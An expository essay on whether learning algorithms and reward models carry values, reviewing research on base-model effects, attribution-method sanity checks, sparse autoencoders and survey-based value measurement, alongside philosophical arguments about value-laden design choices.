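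Differences between tokenisers also complicate comparisons of language models. Only 82 of the Big Two nouns are single tokens in both Gemma and Llama, so the comparison of probabilities used only those. The implicit reward covers all shared tokens, but many are fragments. The tokens that Llama favoured most over Gemma included "Un", "Har" and "Friend", which could be the beginnings of "Unity", "Harmony" and "Friendship", all closer to communion than to agency. If "Friendship" is one token in one model and two in the other, the models' probabilities for "Friend" aren't comparable. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's successive tokens would avoid this by giving a probability for the whole word.

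Even if the rankings hold up on longer answers, whether they amount to values is a further question.

### What annotator identities would add

Christian and colleagues didn't use information about who made the choices in the preference data. The 2025 study did compare reward models with people, using 1.8 million comparisons from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the public ranking and 0.55 with one another. But the website doesn't provide data on individual users, so the researchers couldn't tell whether some users agreed with the Llama-based models and others with the Gemma-based ones.

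Suppose 100 annotators each compare many pairs of answers, one stressing independence and the other family ties, and 40 of them usually choose independence. A researcher could train reward models from Llama and Gemma on everyone's choices, then calculate each model's error for each annotator. If the Llama-based model had lower errors for those 40 and the Gemma-based model for the other 60, the choice of base model would partly determine whose judgments the reward model reproduces. If the two models had the same error for each annotator, the difference in word rankings would have little practical importance for these answers. Elle, in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured whose opinions reward models match and found poor alignment with several demographic groups. Repeating that measurement on reward models that differ only in their base model would show whether the base model affects which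 groups are poorly matched.

Annotator data could also measure how strong the inherited preference is. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, so that some versions strongly favoured one party. They then trained each version again to find the mixture that would make it agree equally with both.

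With supervised fine-tuning, a mixture between 40% and 60% was enough regardless of the starting preference. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to their starting preferences, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of answers from the other party. So the influence of earlier training depends on the method that follows it. DPO's loss has the same form as the usual loss for reward models, so the DPO result might carry over to them, though nobody seems to have tested that.

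Liu and colleagues also report that how much models exaggerated an imbalance in the data depended more on the choice and order of training methods than on the choice of language model. This is only weak evidence against the base model having an influence, because most models in that comparison went through supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers before the final stage, which would have removed much of any preference they had inherited.

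The data contain only each group's majority answer. With individual annotators' choices, a researcher could train reward models from Llama and Gemma on different mixtures of labels from people who favour independence and people who favour family ties. If the Llama-based model needed 60% of its labels from the second group to score both kinds of answer equally, and the Gemma-based model needed 45%, the difference in what they inherited would be equivalent to switching 15% of the labels from one group to the other.

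## Testing whether an explanation shows the algorithm's preference or the method's own

An explanation method that favours the first word of any text would make annotators who mark first words seem to agree with every model. Researchers look for such biases by applying methods to models for which they already know the correct explanation, including models that have learned nothing useful.

### Attribution scores for random labels

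In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on three datasets of artificial 20-token texts with random labels. One dataset contained only periods and commas, and another mixed periods with the words "table" and "the". In the third, every text contained the same punctuation marks in a different order. Because the labels were random, neither the tokens nor their positions could help predict them, and the models did about as well as guessing on new texts.

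The researchers trained each model with ten seeds, then used six attribution methods to find the highest-scoring token in each of 1,000 test texts. Two of the methods are the basic ("vanilla") gradient and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. Two more multiply these results by the input, and the last two are LIME and a version of SHAP. Without any bias, the top token would be equally likely to appear at any position and be of any kind. The table shows how far the results were from this even spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1.

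| Method | Position bias, periods and commas (BERT / ModernBERT) | Token bias, punctuation marks (BERT / ModernBERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.19 / 0.22 |

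The vanilla gradient, applied to ModernBERT, strongly favoured the first token on the periods and commas. The same method and model had almost no position bias (0.05) on the punctuation marks, but had the largest token bias in the study. So a researcher can't measure a method's bias once and subtract it from later results.

Kamp and colleagues controlled for words and positions in the data, so they expect the bias to come from the methods. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the output of a network fine-tuned on random labels may still depend more on the first token than on the others. In that case the vanilla gradient would be right. The better evidence against the methods is that they produced such different results for the same models.

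Deleting tokens could settle this, and Kamp and colleagues tried two standard deletion measures. Both were close to 0 for every method, which they interpret as a sign that the measures don't work on models that failed to learn. A simpler reason may be that the measures average the signed change in the probability of the correct label, so rises and falls can cancel out. With random labels, deleting a token will raise that probability about as often as it lowers it, so the average would be near 0 even if the model depended entirely on the first token. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid the problem.

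They also tested a real task, in which the models detected whether texts described causes. Each text consisted of three sentences, which the researchers put in all six possible orders so that no position should stand out. Here the models were nearly perfect and the biases were smaller. For ModernBERT's explanations of causal texts, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. (Distances over three sentence positions aren't directly comparable with distances over 20 token positions.)

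### Randomising the model

A method that gives the same explanation for a trained network and a random one can't show what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the highlighted images before and after.

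Randomizing the network's weights changed the vanilla gradient, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same image even when every weight was random. Its images looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible in the explanation after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed so much that the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape appears in the explanation whatever the network computes. A text method that multiplies gradients by word embeddings could similarly give larger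 scores to words with large embeddings in any model.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95%. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look sensible to anyone who didn't know the labels were meaningless. This test is closer to the problem with annotators because it checks whether an explanation depends on the labels.

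*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues against using the random-weights test to rank methods. Uninformative images can score highly because noise also changes when the weights do. Randomising only the upper layers also tends to leave the strongest signals from the lower layers in place, so even a faithful explanation may change only partly. This could explain some of the similarity seen with Integrated Gradients, but it hardly explains why an explanation would stay the same after every layer has been randomised. Failing the test badly is therefore strong evidence against a method, while passing is only weak evidence for one.

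### Disagreement between methods

An obvious check is to apply a second explanation method, but the two methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree. The paper uses the interviews to define six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank. If one method's top three words are "damn", "idiot" and "worthless", in that order, and another's are "idiot", "worthless" and "damn", feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

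Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic. They looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement between the vanilla gradient and gradient × input was 0.61, where random choices would give about 0.25. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large segments, while Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. So two methods may agree about which phrase matters even when they disagree about the words in it.

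The researchers also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts in their own work. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, sorts methods partly by how they define a feature's absence, what they compare the input with, and what path they follow between the two. To measure how much "damn" matters, one method might delete it, and another might replace it with words from other comments.

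Agreement between methods can mislead too. Some methods agree because their formulas are similar, such as the vanilla gradient and its smoothed version, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Researchers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control, during training, how much a model's explanations disagree.

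An outlier among the methods deserves suspicion. In the random-label experiments, the method whose chosen positions differed most from those of the other methods was also the furthest from an even spread, for all three datasets and both models. Part of this is arithmetic, because if five methods are close to even, a sixth that isn't will differ from both the even spread and the other five.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

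Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution scores can be useless for predicting how a model reacts to a changed input. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- Completeness: the scores for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
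- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

If a model's output depends only on a comment's crudeness, rated from 0 to 1, the two properties require the score for crudeness to equal the output minus the baseline average. Suppose two models both output 0.6 for a comment with a crudeness of 0.5, and both average 0.4 over the baseline comments. Crudeness gets a score of 0.2 in both. But making the comment slightly cruder could raise the first model's output and lower the second's, because the baseline average depends mostly on the models' outputs for other comments.

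The theorem generalises this. Someone uses the score to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given input, for example whether its output rises or falls. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A person who ignored the model and flipped a coin would reach 1 as well.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary in a range around the input, with some baseline inputs outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy both assumptions.

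Since this is a worst case, training might still produce models for which the scores work. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. They checked how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The vanilla gradient, its smoothed version and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image test was hard because each feature was a single pixel.

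Attribution still works for linear models, and the gradient still correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. Researchers can also run the model on many changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply.

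The theorem doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent, because it requires features with more than a few possible values. Shapley values can still mislead for such words. Suppose a classifier gives a text a 0.5 probability of being harmful when it contains neither "damn" nor "idiot", 0.1 with only "damn", 0.5 with only "idiot" and 0.9 with both. Adding "damn" lowers the probability by 0.4 in a text without "idiot" and raises it by 0.4 in a text with it. The Shapley value of "damn" is the average of these two effects, which is 0, although deleting "damn" from a text with both words would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.5.

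*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs and complete, meaning free of ties. When two features carry nearly the same information, some training runs produce models that rely more on the first, and others produce equally good models that rely more on the second. A ranking that stays the same across runs must therefore be wrong about one kind of model or leave the features tied. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed such instability across runs.

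Ana's swear words and Ben's attacks always occur together in the training comments, as cues do when a researcher creates underspecified data. Ranks that change between runs are a nuisance when explaining one model, but they are the result of interest when studying the learning algorithm. If swear words rank first in 20 of 25 runs and the scores are faithful, the algorithm usually prefers Ana's cue.

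Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over many models, and give a formula for how many:

number of models = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the gap between runs / average gap)²

If the difference between two features' SHAP scores is normally distributed across models, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes 11 models for there to be only about a 5% chance that the average scores are in the wrong order. Averaging reduces random variation between training runs but not SHAP's own bias, which would affect every score.

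### Features that a network represents strongly

Researchers can measure which features account for most of a network's internal activity instead of scoring words. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether this shows what the network computes. They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones, with two separate outputs. The easy output was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, and each feature determined one output.

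The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last internal layer and the hard one about 5%, according to *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025). A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature.

The variance can be this unequal even when the features matter equally. Suppose one unit in a layer is 10 if a comment contains swearing and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if the comment contains a personal attack and 0 otherwise. If half of the comments contain swearing and, independently, half contain an attack, the variances are 25 and 0.25, so swearing accounts for 99% of the total. But if the next layer multiplies the first unit by 1 and the second by 10, swearing and attacks change the output by the same amount.

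Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Rarer features also explained less variance, even when the network computed them just as well. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

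The strength of a representation therefore partly reflects training, which is useful for studying inductive bias. It can also affect what a model learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's internal activity, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. They then tested the classifiers on cases where the features conflicted. When both features had been good predictors, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A pretrained model that represents swearing more strongly than attacks might similarly follow Ana's labels more than Ben's after fine-tuning on comments where the two agree.

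A feature's strength doesn't show how much the current outputs depend on it. To test this dependence, the researchers shifted the internal activity along each feature's direction. They could flip every answer about one feature without affecting answers about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. Variance alone would have suggested that the hard feature mattered less.

A strong representation also doesn't always mean that the network learned the feature early. The ResNet, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour although it had learned colour first. Small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the Adam optimiser ended up slightly favouring the hard features. The researchers built these networks for the purpose, so the results are a reason for caution but don't provide a correction that could be applied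 to a large language model.

Comparing two algorithms by the similarity of their internal activity has the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues show that networks trained only on hard tasks can look more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. The computer's intermediate values would look meaningless to anyone without the key, even though the final answer is correct.

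### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the features a network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 known features in artificial data, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance, which people would normally take as a sign of success.

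The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features, which could be a serious problem for studying minority judgments. If Eli's labels differ from everyone else's only on slurs that a group uses about itself, the relevant feature is rare, and an autoencoder might not recover it.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the activity of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions they had partly fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output.

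But these baselines weren't equally random. The close matches for interpretability and editing came from a baseline that let each feature's direction move away from its random start, as long as its cosine similarity to that start stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful one, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were fixed completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. The results show that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, but not that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing.

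*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomised the language model instead, and found that autoencoders often got similar interpretability scores on random and trained models. Even a random network passes on information about which words are in a text, and a feature that responds to a particular word is easy to describe. A clear description of a feature therefore doesn't prove that the model learned it.

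In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help with a practical task. They trained simple classifiers to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had been on the front page. Some classifiers used the raw activity of Gemma-2-9B, and others used autoencoder features of that activity. For each question, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data. Including the autoencoder classifiers among the candidates slightly lowered the average result on test data. Including them also didn't help when examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. On new kinds of text, classifiers using autoencoder features often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activity.

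A researcher who only wants to predict an annotator's labels may not need an autoencoder. An autoencoder's advantage is that its features have names, but those names need testing. One test is to amplify a feature and see whether the model's output changes as the name suggests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with 90 autoencoders in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They found a rank correlation of 0.30 between an autoencoder's interpretability and how well it steered the output, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better at steering about 65% of the time. When they used only the features that most affected the model's predictions, the correlation disappeared.

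Many features also change when researchers train the autoencoder again. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs features from two runs and counts a pair as the same feature if their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when the autoencoder used 64 features at a time, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features were stable (an AUC of 0.87), so a researcher can identify features that are likely to be unstable without training several autoencoders.

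Unstable features may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, but groups of them covered the same few dimensions from run to run. Different runs can describe the same dimensions with different features, just as a point on a map can be described by its distances north and east of a town, or north-east and south-east of it. If one autoencoder has a feature for "insults" and another for "insults in informal writing", the annotators' weights on these features will differ even with the same annotators and texts.

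Movva and colleagues compare annotators through named features. In such comparisons, a difference between two annotators that appears with one autoencoder but not another may come from how the autoencoder divided up the texts. Predicting each annotator's labels from all the features together should give more stable results than comparing annotators on a single feature.

### Five tests, in order

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on the comments where Ana and Ben agree. On test comments that contain both a swear word and an attack, Integrated Gradients gives the swear word the highest score 80% of the time. Before concluding that the algorithm prefers Ana's rule, the researcher can run five tests. The first two don't require looking at the classifier's own explanations, so it is best to run them before choosing an explanation method. A researcher who has already seen the explanations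 may be tempted to keep whichever method gives the expected answer.

1. Plant a preference. Train one model on Ana's labels and another on Ben's, including comments where they disagree, and check that each model has learned its annotator's rule. If swear words come top 90% of the time for Ana's model and 20% for Ben's, then 80% points to Ana. If the figures are 85% and 78%, the method hardly distinguishes the two rules. This catches methods that give similar explanations whatever a model has learned. It misses failures on weaker preferences, since a method may detect only large differences like those in the Alice and Bob test and the authority-word check. To find the limit, the researcher can plant weaker ones, for example by using Ana's label for 60% of the disputed comments and Ben's for the rest.

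2. Randomise the model. Apply the method to a network with random weights, and to the same pretrained model fine-tuned on shuffled labels. If swear words still come top 80% of the time in the random network, the method is probably responding to the words themselves. If this happens only with shuffled labels, the cause may be something the model learned in pretraining, which is part of the learning algorithm and worth investigating. The test misses methods that respond to the weights in the wrong way, including those that produce noise.

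3. Use a second method, preferably one that defines absence differently. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are too similar to check each other, so deleting words or fitting LIME would be a better choice. This catches peculiarities of a single method. It misses errors that both methods share, and if they disagree it doesn't show which is wrong.

4. Repeat everything with several seeds. This applies to the classifier and also to any explanation method that involves training or random sampling, such as a sparse autoencoder. It catches results that depend on one lucky run. It misses errors that recur in every run, like a method's constant preference for the first token. The researcher should report the individual runs as well as the average, which can hide a split between them.

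5. Change the input. Remove the swear word from some comments and the attack from others, and compare the effect on the output with that of removing random words. This catches false claims about what the output depends on, whichever method they came from. It misses words that can replace each other. If "worthless" and "idiot" are each enough to make a comment harmful, deleting either one changes nothing, so the researcher should also delete them together. Deletion can leave odd sentences that the model handles unpredictably, which is why natural edits, tested on many retrained models as Shah and colleagues did with images, are more convincing. And since removing a swear word usually makes a comment less informal too, telling Ana's rule from Cem's still takes edits that change only the style.

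## When a learned preference may be called a value

If all five tests agree, the researcher can say that the algorithm prefers Ana's rule to Ben's. Some philosophers would go further and say that no learning algorithm can be free of values.

### The underdetermination argument

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to self-interest and worldly pressure, could build a value-free algorithm. Her argument against this has roughly five steps:

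1. Any finite set of data fits more than one rule.
2. To reach a conclusion, a learner therefore needs assumptions that don't come from the data.
3. Someone has to choose these assumptions. Defenders of value-free science say the choice can depend on epistemic values alone, meaning qualities that are supposed to lead to the truth, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity.
4. But nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social and political ones.
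5. So social and political values help to determine the assumptions, and with them the algorithm.

The first two steps restate Mitchell's argument, and few people dispute them. Most of the disagreement is about step 4, which Johnson supports in two ways, both drawn from the philosopher Helen Longino.

Scientists often treat consistency with accepted theories as an epistemic value. Someone who thinks those theories have helped to hide the oppression of women has a reason to value novelty instead. Longino argues that both preferences are partly political, since preferring consistency favours the status quo.

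A value like simplicity can also take on the politics of its setting. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson attributes this to the simplifying assumption that male metabolism was the standard.

The Ambien example doesn't fully support step 4. The assumption was false for women, so we can criticise it for inaccuracy without mentioning politics. The example does show that a simplification can harm one group much more than another.

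Johnson also argues that deciding how accurate a program must be involves ethics, because errors do more harm in some uses than in others. A program that recognises people with 75% accuracy could be good enough to switch on office lights, but not to steer a car. Johnson says this applies even if the program only reports probabilities and leaves the decisions to its users, because the probabilities can be wrong too and judges do change their sentences in response to risk scores.

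### Epistemic reasons for design choices

In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg agrees that values enter the design of learning algorithms but finds Johnson's argument too quick. An engineer can choose an assumption because she believes it is true. For example, in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits. They applied the same small filters across the whole image, because a filter that detects a useful shape in one place will probably be useful elsewhere. This is a belief about images, and they used it to make the network more accurate. Nobody can prove that it will hold for all future images, but appealing to social values wouldn't prove it either.

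Sterkenburg makes a similar reply to the philosopher Ravit Dotan, who argues from the "no free lunch" theorems that accuracy can't decide between hypotheses. One of these theorems implies that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, but only if every possible way of labelling the world is equally likely. The tie between yes and no in the example with sixteen strings depended on the same assumption. Sterkenburg points out that treating all labellings as equally likely is itself a strong assumption, since it amounts to saying that nothing can be learned.

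Practical considerations also affect how engineers turn these ideas into a working program. LeCun's team wanted few misread digits, but gradient descent can't minimise a simple count of errors, so they minimised squared error instead. Squared error wasn't the only reasonable substitute for this task. They also chose starting weights partly for convenience. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such considerations count as values in Johnson's sense. He adds that engineers can't always separate the choice of a loss from the choice of which problem to solve, and that social considerations probably affect both.

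This seems right about designers' reasons. But a choice can also unintentionally affect whose judgments a model reproduces. An engineer might pick an optimiser because it is fast, and that choice might make the model reproduce Ana's judgments instead of Ben's. Sterkenburg sets such effects aside because almost every choice affects something people care about. For annotators, though, the size and direction of the effect matter, and finding them takes the kinds of measurement described in the previous sections.

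Research fields make some choices collectively. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) argues that the success of deep learning encouraged researchers to compare methods where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where deep learning does best. These comparisons favour organisations that can afford the data and computing power, even if each researcher only wants an accurate model.

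### Bias in the algorithm itself

LeCun has said that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that algorithms can be biased too, if "algorithm" means a set of rules for a particular task. Alphabetical order is a fair way to divide people between registration desks. But when Toronto-area school boards used it to fill online classes in 2020, they reached the end of the alphabet before they had hired enough teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data would not have helped.

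Stinson also discusses k-means, a standard method for sorting data into a chosen number of clusters. It chooses the cluster centres that minimise the total squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. Suppose a researcher sorts 105 annotators into two clusters by the percentage of comments they flag. Fifty flag none, fifty flag 10% and five flag 30%. The solution with the smallest total puts the five strict annotators with those who flag 10%, in a cluster centred on 11.8%. Giving the five their own cluster would raise the total from 1,818 to 2,500, because the other hundred would then have to share a centre. If the researcher then writes guidelines for each cluster, the strict annotators will get guidelines better suited to those who flag 10%.

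Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose. Waters and Honenberger define bias as breaking a relevant standard of symmetry, as a biased coin does, and recommend stating which standard is broken and whether that is bad in context. Here the broken standard is that the centres should represent each group equally well.

Stinson also separates where a bias is located from responsibility for it. In this example, the bias is in what k-means minimises, but the researcher may not have known about it.

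### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that an algorithm "has values" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The algorithm favours a feature | Conflict cases after training on underspecified data, with several training runs and a second algorithm for comparison |
| The algorithm favours some people's judgments | Errors on each annotator's own labels, corrected for inconsistency, and a second algorithm trained on the same labels |
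| The designers made a value-laden choice | The alternatives they had, their reasons, and who stood to gain or lose |
| The trained model holds a value | Behaviour that survives changes of wording and carries over to new situations, including some where a simpler habit would lead to different behaviour |

None of these claims implies the others. If all annotators judge comments by their swear words, an algorithm that favours swear words as a cue doesn't favour anyone in particular. Measurements of a model can't reveal why its designers built it as they did, and designers with strong values can still produce a model that doesn't reflect them.

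The claim that a trained model holds a value is the most contentious, because philosophers disagree about what holding a value involves. The standard in the table concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the model to be conscious. It also applies to one model at a time, so attributing the value to the learning algorithm would require finding it in models from most training runs.

### A preference for short answers

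Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to short answers. To test whether the learning algorithm favours brevity, a researcher could train several reward models on pairs in which the better answer is always shorter and more accurate. If most of them score a short, inaccurate answer above a long, accurate one, the algorithm favours brevity over accuracy as a cue, at least with these data.

This preference might favour some annotators over others, since people reading on a phone may want much shorter answers than people learning a subject. To test this, the researcher would need pairs of equally accurate answers of different lengths, with each annotator's choices recorded separately. The researcher could then compare the reward model with one trained on the same pairs by another algorithm. If the first model makes fewer errors on the phone readers' choices and more on the learners' choices,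 its algorithm favours the phone readers' judgments.

The designers might have added a penalty for length to save computing costs or because they thought users' time was important, or they might have added no penalty and got the preference by accident. All three histories could lead to the same scores, so the researcher would have to look at design documents or ask the designers to find out which one occurred.

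To test whether a language model trained with these scores values brevity, the researcher could give it tasks that call for brevity in something other than its own answers. A model that values readers' time should cut padding when it edits someone's report, and recommend a short meeting over a long one when both would achieve the same result. It should also write at length when a reader needs the detail. If it answers everything in two sentences but adds padding to other people's reports, it has a habit of stopping early.

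### A preference for majority opinion

Majority opinion depends on the annotators as well as the text, since the same comment can be acceptable to most people in one group and offensive to most in another. To test whether an algorithm favours the majority opinion, a researcher has to change which opinion is in the majority. If 60% of annotators follow Ana's rule and the model follows it too, the researcher can retrain with 60% following Ben's. An algorithm that favours the majority will switch to Ben's rule, while one that favours swear words may keep following Ana's.

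Algorithms do tend to make smaller errors on annotators who agree with others, but careless labelling could explain part of that pattern.

The designers' choice is easier to examine here. Consider the earlier formula that gives each annotator an offset from the average rating and uses a penalty λ to pull it towards zero. Suppose ten people rate ten comments each. Nine of them share the common view, and the tenth tends to rate 2 points higher. Individual ratings also vary randomly around each person's tendency, with a variance of 4. The expected squared errors in the estimated offsets are

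| λ | Each of the nine | The tenth person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The average error is lowest at λ = 10, so an engineer who wants accurate predictions has a good epistemic reason to choose it. But that setting nearly triples the tenth person's error compared with no penalty. The largest error is lowest at λ = 1. The engineer can learn from the data what each setting does, but not whether to minimise the average error or the largest one.

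This supports Johnson's conclusion better than the Ambien example does, because a person who cares only about accuracy still has to decide whose accuracy counts. Stinson makes the same point more generally, arguing that maximising average accuracy tends to favour the majority, even though it may seem like an obvious goal.

A trained model may reproduce majority opinion because it values majority rule, or only because it learned the opinions that were popular in its training data. To distinguish these, a researcher could tell the model that most people in a town now hold the opposite view and ask what the town council should do. The recommendation should change if the model values majority rule and stay the same if it has only learned the old majority's opinion.

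### Word lists and survey answers

Before deciding that a model holds a value, researchers need a measure that captures that value and not something else. Word lists alone are a weak measure. Llama-based reward models rank words about agency higher than Gemma-based ones do, but a high score for "freedom" may show only that the word is a good answer to a question about great things. A valid measure should also predict the model's choices when none of the listed words appear, such as when the model compares advice to move abroad for a job with advice to stay near an ailing parent.

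*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A model could therefore seem to hold one country's opinions or another's depending on the layout of the questionnaire.

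The models also judged cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Asking for an explanation before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (0.77), but almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015). So some measured preferences are much more stable than others. Asking for reasons also may not be a superficial change, since a model that reasons first may reach a better-considered answer.

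Khan and colleagues then re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed clear preferences among the 11 countries tested when it had to favour one of two, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. They conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question.

The neutral answers don't fully settle this, because GPT-4o may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer to such questions while still treating people differently in other tasks. One could test this by asking it to allocate a limited supply of medicine, changing only the countries' names between requests. If the allocations didn't change, the forced choices would look like a way of breaking ties. If they changed in the same direction as the forced choices, the preference would matter in practice, even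 if the model's survey answers were neutral.

All five models are now old, so these effects may differ in size in current ones. Khan and colleagues also say their results don't make such surveys fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to disprove their own findings, which would make it harder to report only the question format that gives the expected result.

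### Why group averages don't describe individuals

If half of a country's people answer 0 and the other half answer 1, a model that answers 0.5 matches the national average but no individual's answer.

Real differences between groups can also be small compared with differences within them. If people's answers within each country have a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.114 between two countries' averages is about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the gap in the agency and communion rankings. We therefore learn little about whether a model agrees with a particular person from knowing that it is closer to their country's average.

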